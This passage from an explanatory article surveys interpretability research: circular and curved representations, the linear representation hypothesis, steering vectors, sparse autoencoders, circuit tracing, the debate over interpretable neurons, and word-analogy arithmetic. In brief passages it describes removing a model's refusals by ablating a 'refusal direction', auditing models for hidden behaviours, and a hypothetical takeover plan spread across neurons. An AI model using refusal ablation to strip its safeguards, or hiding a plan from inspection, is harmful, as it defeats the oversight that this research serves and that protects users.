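They then patched activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made it answer 14 or 114. Counting answers like 114 as correct, the model gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. The patches also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March and would be at the same point on a circle of twelve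 months.

This also explains some of the model's mistakes. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong. Patching showed that in 63 per cent of its failures on such questions, the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but had trouble turning it into a month.

The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 and 24 share a position because they have the same last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found that three models store numbers as spirals built from several such circles, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. The model used the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Steering with probes trained only on sums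 also changed the calendar answers, although the steering had to be ten times the natural strength.

The two studies used different models and don't necessarily conflict. The model could use the circle at the token "August" to store the month it has read, and do the calculation elsewhere in another form. A circle in the activations doesn't by itself show that the model computes by rotating around it.

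### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line moves activations through a region where they normally don't occur. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether this matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations in layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. These also form a loop for weekdays, because the model gives a little probability to the days next to its answer.

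They moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either straight or along the curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer went from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words gained more probability than any day. They measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering:

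| Task | Straight path | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average the curved path was about 2.8 times better. This is partly expected, because the curve passes through averages of real activations and the straight path often doesn't. A second test makes the result more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve as a target. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did. The fit (R²) was 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, but only 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

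The shape can also be a surface that the model forms while reading a prompt. In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of these words, generated by a random walk on the grid. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and steering along one dimension of the surface changed the row while leaving the column almost unchanged.

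Both this study and the one on calendar arithmetic come largely from Goodfire, an interpretability company that presents such work in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). In the opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire argues that curved structure is common across models. One example is a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes like "door" through "car" to poor ones like "wire". A later post, *Meandering on Manifolds*, tracks how a model's representation of emotions moves across a curved surface as the model reads short stories. Goodfire also calls linear models of representation "surprisingly powerful" in the opening post, and says that straight steering vectors should work well where the concept is linear.

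### Categories as polytopes and lattices

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) therefore represents such concepts as vectors with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. If animals were divided into mammals, birds and fish, the vectors for these three groups would be the corners of a triangle.

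The hierarchy implies that the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal", so that making an animal more specific doesn't make it more or less of an animal. The paper reports support for this in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles and polytopes turn up practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, so we learn little about animals by finding one. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a similar problem with the angles. Suppose we replace the vector for "animal" with a random vector r as a control. If m is the vector for "mammal", then (m − r)·r = m·r − r·r. In a high-dimensional space m·r is close to zero,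 but r·r is not, so arithmetic alone makes the control fail the right-angle test. Doing better than this control is therefore not strong evidence of a hierarchy.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds categories out of attributes instead. Each attribute, such as having feathers, has a direction d and a threshold t, and an item v has the attribute if v·d ≥ t. This cuts the space in two. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold, so "bird" might be the overlap of the regions for having feathers, laying eggs and flying. Adding "can hunt" leaves a smaller region, for birds of prey. (Real categories are messier, since penguins don't fly, so Xiong also uses a graded version.)

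These regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above them. The lower concept has all the attributes of both, and the upper one has only those they share. Xiong proves that thresholded attribute directions always produce a lattice, but so does any table of objects and attributes, so experiments have to show that the model's directions recover the right table. Xiong reports evidence of this for five WordNet domains, including animals, food and events, using GPT-4o to supply the attributes and the correct labels.

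Xiong's lattice is still linear in the sense that it consists of directions and cut-off points. The weekday circle can count as linear too. Engels and colleagues separate the hypothesis into two claims, that each concept lies along a line and that an activation is a sum of a few concepts, and reject only the first. The circle lies in a flat plane, and the model can add the vector in that plane to the vectors for other concepts. Recurrent networks, an older design, provide a more serious exception. Csordás and colleagues found that they can store a word's position in the length of a vector rather than its direction, which forms concentric layers like those of an onion.

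### What it would take to test the hypothesis

By the end of 2025, 612 papers had used the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that most of these papers rely on an unfalsifiable weak version, which says that some concepts are linear. If a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can say that the hypothesis doesn't cover that one.

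They propose fixing four things in advance: the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. A concept y is then linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b for which

E[loss(W h + b, y)] ≤ ε

That is, a linear probe's average error on activations h from that layer must stay below a tolerance ε. They treat the claim that the model uses this information as separate.

How well a linear probe works can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In the Othello-playing transformer, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and these reached 99 per cent accuracy. Earlier linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which had looked like evidence against a linear representation.

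Further training can also change a concept's direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In both versions, a linear probe ranked every reasoning problem above every factual question, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.45. A direction found before this training would therefore have been a poor guide afterwards. Nabi used only 400 examples. The direction may also largely reflect vocabulary, because a classifier given only the words in the prompts was 96 per cent accurate.

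Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even a precise statement of this hypothesis can mix up several different ones. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, but they behave differently if we change the coordinates. When we double the first number in every activation, a displacement's first number doubles too, but a probe's first weight has to halve to give the same score. Comparing the two by cosine therefore makes sense only once we have chosen an inner product.

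Yao and colleagues' main example is work on refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues caused refusals by adding a vector to the model's activations, an intervention whose effect depends on the vector's length. They prevented refusals by removing the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. They took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but say they concern different mathematical objects.

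Park and colleagues' formal account partly answers this criticism. Their inner product converts between probes and steering vectors, as Yao and colleagues ask, but only at the last layer, and their account doesn't fully determine which inner product to use. The survey's criticism also doesn't invalidate individual findings. A steering vector that works in one model still works there even if the general hypothesis is false, but researchers can't cite that success to justify assuming linearity for another concept in another layer.

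### When steering vectors fail

Steering vectors often work on average but fail on particular prompts, and sometimes they have the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, investigates why, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. To make a steering vector, Braun subtracted the activation for the second answer from the activation for the first, then averaged these differences across questions.

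Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. The steps around the weekday circle point in such different directions that they cancel out completely. Changing the format of the training prompts made less difference. Braun compared seven formats, which produced vectors with different directions but similar performance.

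Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The differences might point in different directions because a set of questions lumps several behaviours together, or because the model has no single concept for the behaviour. Correlations across 36 datasets in one model can't show which explanation is right, but they do give researchers an easy check to run before relying on a steering vector.

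Steering along a curve might help if Braun is right, but the successful language-model experiments all used concepts whose layout the researchers already knew, such as weekdays, ages or a grid they designed. Nobody has a comparable layout for flattery or honesty. Goodfire has since developed block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions that tend to be active together. Each group spans a subspace of several dimensions, so researchers can use the method to find a curved shape without knowing in advance which concept it belongs to.

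## Concepts as single neurons or learned sparse features

To find a direction with a probe or a difference of means, researchers must first choose a concept and collect examples of it. Two other methods start from the model itself. Researchers can work out what single neurons respond to, or they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break activations down into features and then work out what those features mean. Most of the field switched from neurons to SAEs in 2023, but several 2026 studies argue that neurons deserved more attention.

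### More concepts than neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. They can't tell from its activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

The standard explanation was superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the argument with a network of 1,000 neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than it needs. It can represent more if each concept is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

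Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs three concepts, Greece, China and France. The best it can do is to spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- Greece: (1, 0)
- China: (−0.5, 0.87)
- France: (−0.5, −0.87)

We read off a concept by projecting the activation onto that concept's direction. If the text is only about Greece, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, and the difference is called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference in this case. If Greece and China are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts are read at half strength. If all three concepts are active, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost.

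Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three tokens in 10,000. Larger spaces also help, because random directions in them are almost at right angles to each other. However, small amounts of interference still add up when many concepts are active.

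Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first is positive for Greece and negative for China and France. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both activate the first neuron, but they don't interfere because they are at right angles. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that researchers often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, although a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, distinguishes them. The distinction matters because the researchers who built the first toy models of superposition regarded polysemantic neurons as their best evidence that superposition happens in real networks.

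### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained an SAE on a small one-layer language model instead. An SAE takes an activation x, computes a list of feature strengths f, and uses them to rebuild the activation as x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The list f is much longer than x. For an activation of 4,096 numbers it might have 32,768 entries, one per feature. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and b and c are constants that the SAE learns along with the matrices. In the basic version, training minimises

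loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them are zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_dec must keep a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the second term by shrinking the features and stretching the columns.

Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the three country directions above, for both encoding and decoding, with its constants set to zero. For Greece alone, it gives f = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds the activation perfectly. For Greece and China together, it gives f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and x̂ = (0.25, 0.43), which has half the correct length and a squared error of 0.25. So even an SAE that has learned the right directions makes errors when concepts occur together.

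The features have no names at first, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description of it. One test of the description is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Another is to change the feature's strength and see what the model does. In 2024, Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

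### Doubts about learned dictionaries

Researchers found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights scored about as well on common aggregate metrics as SAEs trained on trained transformers. These metrics average over many features. One example is how well automatic descriptions of the features predict when they are active.

One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Even in a random transformer, "Greece" has its own embedding, and random layers may largely preserve the differences between tokens. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on "Greece", and the description "the word Greece" will predict its activations very well. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show what the network learned in training.

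This objection concerns average scores and doesn't cast doubt on every feature. The same researchers accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. A network with random weights would be very unlikely to have a single feature that responds both to pictures of a bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. But a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found such features unless researchers also report the score for a random network.

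According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that learned separate dictionaries for the same model also reported different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion.

We should expect some disagreement, because the training loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction and doesn't favour any one way of dividing up concepts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains that each SAE feature captures only part of a curved shape. One SAE might cover the circle of weekdays with seven narrow features and another with four broad ones. The sparsity penalty can also distort features through what researchers call absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for cities and another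 for Beijing, activating only one of them incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both. The SAE may therefore build "city" into the Beijing feature and leave the city feature at zero for Beijing. Anyone who reads the city feature would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Beijing as a city.

Two dictionaries could differ without either being wrong, as a road map and a relief map of the same country do. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to find something useful in the activations, but it helps less if the aim is to list the concepts the model itself uses.

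The evidence on usefulness is also mixed. On the AxBench benchmark, simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) notes a response whose title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

### Tracing how units cause one another

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, we also need to know how its features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) maps these effects in an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the answer. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs.

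In Anthropic's best-known example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The obvious way to reach the answer, Austin, is to first identify the state as Texas, which the question doesn't mention. But the model could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. An attribution graph can help distinguish these two possibilities, because it shows whether the influence of "Dallas" passes through units that represent Texas.

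Non-linear steps in a network make it hard to measure how much each unit contributes to the output. Researchers therefore hold certain quantities constant at the values they had on the prompt being studied, including the weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens. The remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants, so the units' contributions can be added together.

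Here is a small example with invented numbers. A "Texas" unit has an activation of 4, of which 3 comes from a "Dallas" unit and 1 from a "state" unit. Each point of "Texas" adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", so the unit contributes 2 points in total. The share that flows from "Dallas" through "Texas" is

(3 / 4) × 2 = 1.5 points

and the other 0.5 comes from "state". If a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributed only 0.1, we could conclude that the model mostly went through Texas on this prompt.

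Because the attention weights are held constant in this calculation, the graph can show that information from "Dallas" reached the last token but not why a head attended to "Dallas". Each graph describes only one prompt. Since the graph is an approximation, researchers have to confirm it by changing the units in the original model.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of tracing needs learned features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored every unit by its contribution to this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. Then they set all other units of the same kind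 to their average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

If m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

Suppose the full model prefers "does" by 4 points, the model with every unit averaged out has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers "does" by 3.6 points. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which should leave almost no preference.

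Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output instead of its hidden layer. The non-linear function in an MLP acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with those coordinates during training. The output coordinates are not favored in this way. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in the hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits in the output. The hidden-layer circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but switching to RelP, a more accurate way of computing contributions, closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions.

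The comparison gave the SAEs an advantage by letting their circuits include the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. But subject–verb agreement is a simple task with a clear right answer. The attention heads also kept working normally when the researchers averaged out neurons, so 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. Llama's neurons can be positive or negative, and the two signs often go with different meanings. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and computes

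activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

where SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The gate determines whether the neuron is active, and the second factor can have either sign. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and label them separately.

The automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had used learned features to find the same groups in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer as expected in every case except "state". For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. They could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state (such as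 from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of 50 similar questions by scaling the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group.

The interventions are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, but the labels for the neuron groups are only approximate. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, so most of the circuit has no explanation yet. The connections are even harder to interpret. On the grammar task, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

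### Are neural networks "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons have one understandable job and that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce that evidence, having co-authored the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

The new reading is that the neuron detects a pointed, V-like shape, found in both cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle. It is easy to find a common property for any two things after the fact, so the reading also has to predict other cases, which it does fairly well. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later revised the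 essay to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Where a neuron's meanings do differ, Cammarata explains most cases by "recursive generalisation", in which the neuron branches out during training from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary. Another neuron, described in a review in the newsletter thezvi, responded to "pr" but also to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained words with "pr".

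Superposition, unlike recursive generalisation, predicts that smaller networks will mix unrelated concepts more, because they have less room. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly understandable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger ones had several for particular kinds of car. Improving the architecture, while keeping the original size and training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. This is the essay's best evidence, but it comes from image models and relies on judgements about what counts as interpretable.

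Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages.

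GPT-2 XL, an older model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. Cammarata now finds that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times.

These two numbers measure different things. The 2023 project had a language model write a description of each neuron, and scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The new figure is the share of neurons that Cammarata, with the help of much better AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. A neuron for the Titanic could pass this test and fail the old one, if its weaker activations were hard to predict. So we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better descriptions and how much from an easier test. Sample size matters little here, since 500 neurons give a margin of error of only about 4 percentage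 points. Comparing 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen would be even less informative, because the model is different too.

Even if each neuron represented a single concept, the rest of the model would still have superposition. Each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, where at most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. If the neurons represent more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, which causes interference for a probe or an SAE on the residual stream.

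### Testing the claim about neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these MLPs on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent, which supports the decision to focus on strong activations.

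They also tested descriptions of neurons, which AI agents had written after running experiments. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This was an easy test, because even a vague description such as "places in America" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that any such replacement could undo. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have one role or one dominant role, but they concede that some are polysemantic.

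Their figure for weak activations comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many per token. Individual neurons may be easier to understand in a larger model, but explaining any single prediction takes many more of them.

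Weak activations may also have their own meanings. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different ranges of one neuron's activation can correspond to different concepts. Changing a neuron only within one concept's range damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron did.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method for separating the meanings that a neuron mixes, using only the weights and without running the model on any text. The method projects a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for every token. A neuron with one clear meaning has very high scores for a few related tokens and scores near zero for the rest, a pattern with high kurtosis. For a mixed neuron, the method searches for rotations of the weights that produce this pattern.

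### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most labels for neurons describe the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) focuses instead on what a neuron outputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so unrelated inputs may activate it because they require the same output.

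One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both when the answer to a question is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases.

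They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. If the link between Beijing and China is spread across many neurons in the same way, no single neuron holds it, but researchers could still interpret the neurons involved.

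Whether the "John" neuron represents one concept depends on how we define a concept. Its one output is the word "John", but the two Johns are different people who share only a name. If a concept is what a model treats as the same across different wordings, this neuron represents a word and not a person. Counting its output as a single concept makes neurons seem more specific to single concepts than a test of meaning would.

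Nanda makes a similar objection to Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda calls the work interesting but thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and several of its examples are still polysemantic. The Hindustan Times reports another worry, that partly understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when active with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct without revealing the plan. Researchers can look for such combinations with attribution graphs and tests on groups of neurons, but the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons.

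Some practical uses may not require a complete picture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them without further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

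## Word analogies as vector arithmetic

A direction can stand for a single concept, such as being a capital, but "capital of" links two items. The oldest geometric proposal treats a relation as the difference between two vectors. If the step from Athens to Greece is the same as the step from Beijing to China, adding that step to "Beijing" gives "China". For an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D", the rule is

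D ≈ B − A + C

Researchers call B − A the offset. If the rule holds exactly, the four points form a parallelogram, because the side from A to B is parallel to the side from C to D and just as long.

Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, with Athens at (4, 1), Greece at (4, 3), Beijing at (1, 1) and China at (1, 3). Then Greece − Athens + Beijing = (4 − 4 + 1, 3 − 1 + 1) = (1, 3), which is the vector for China.

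### From kinship terms to word2vec

The rule comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, assumed that people store concepts as points in a mental space, and that they complete the analogy "A is to B as C is to ?" by choosing the answer closest to the ideal point, C + B − A. They illustrated this with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with "son" at (0, 0, 0) and "aunt" at (1, 1, 1). If the three numbers stand for sex, generation and being outside the direct line of descent, "daughter" is (1, 0, 0) and "uncle" is (0, 1, 1). The ideal answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to ?" is then (0, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), or "aunt".

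To test this properly, they used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had built from people's ratings of how different the animals were. They gave 35 students problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to", with four possible answers each. The students' first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

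Forty years later, *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found the same pattern in vectors that a neural network had learned from text. King − man + woman was very close to "queen", although nobody had trained the network on analogies. The example became famous through word2vec, a program that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. GloVe, a similar program, fits its vectors to counts of how often words appear together. Such co-occurrence statistics can be enough to produce parallelograms. Both programs give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, whereas a transformer's activation for a word also depends on the text before it.

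### Why the nearest word is usually an input

The sum rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so researchers choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, usually excluding A, B and C. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested word2vec vectors on a standard set of analogies without this exclusion. The nearest word was C in 93 per cent of cases and B in another 5 per cent. For the Athens sentence, the arithmetic would then normally return "Beijing".

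We can reproduce this by moving China to (3, 2) in the example above. The sum is still (1, 3), which is 2 units from Beijing and 2.24 from China, so the rule returns Beijing. If we exclude the inputs, China is the only word left and the rule appears to succeed, even though the two offsets, (0, 2) and (2, 1), point 63 degrees apart.

More generally, let p be the offset B − A and q the offset D − C. The sum is C + p, so its distance from C is the length of p, and its distance from D is the length of p − q. D is closer only if

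p · q > ‖q‖² / 2

When the offsets are equally long, they must be less than 60 degrees apart. Real word pairs usually fail this requirement. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the offsets in the standard test are not similar enough for the arithmetic, and that this isn't just because they are short.

Excluding the inputs is reasonable, since a person wouldn't answer "Beijing" either, but it means the right answer can come from C's neighbours without any help from the offset. Linzen ignored the first pair and returned the nearest neighbour of C, which was correct for 70 per cent of plurals (such as "banana" and "bananas"). Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45 per cent of them right. Over all 14 categories, the full rule scored 60 per cent and the nearest neighbour only 24, so the offset does help, though how much varies a lot by relation.

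Linzen also reversed the problems. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90 per cent from city to country but 53 per cent from country to city. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, because reversing a problem only changes the offset's sign.

Rogers, Drozd and Li, in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that two more accurate methods also depend on how similar the words' vectors are, and are weakest on pairs whose vectors are far apart. This fits poorly with Gentner's account of analogy, in which the atom and the solar system make a good analogy although they look nothing alike.

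### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

Researchers at Northeastern University had identified two types of attention head in earlier work, and they used these heads to separate a word's meaning from its spelling in a large language model's activations.

Both are induction heads, which help a model repeat something from earlier in the text. Suppose the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and has already occurred once. When the model reads "w" again, a token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. This is enough to copy text word for word, but it doesn't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", which has different tokens and a different number of them.

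Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words. They wrote prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a name such as "waxwing", then repeated the string and the first token of the name. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They patched each head's output from the first version into the second, at the token just before the repeated name, and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's *second* token. A head that carries only the next token would not help, because the prompt already contains that token. Heads that raise this probability a lot are concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of names and measured the probability of the very next token.

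As a control, they checked whether any head also raised the probability of the second token in a random string. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names, which suggests that concept heads copy meaningful units and not just several tokens at once. Token heads attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept heads attend to the last token of the word.

Ablating the concept heads in Llama-2-7b made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. Llama-3-8b, after the same ablation, turned a Python loop it was supposed to copy into a one-line expression that does the same thing.

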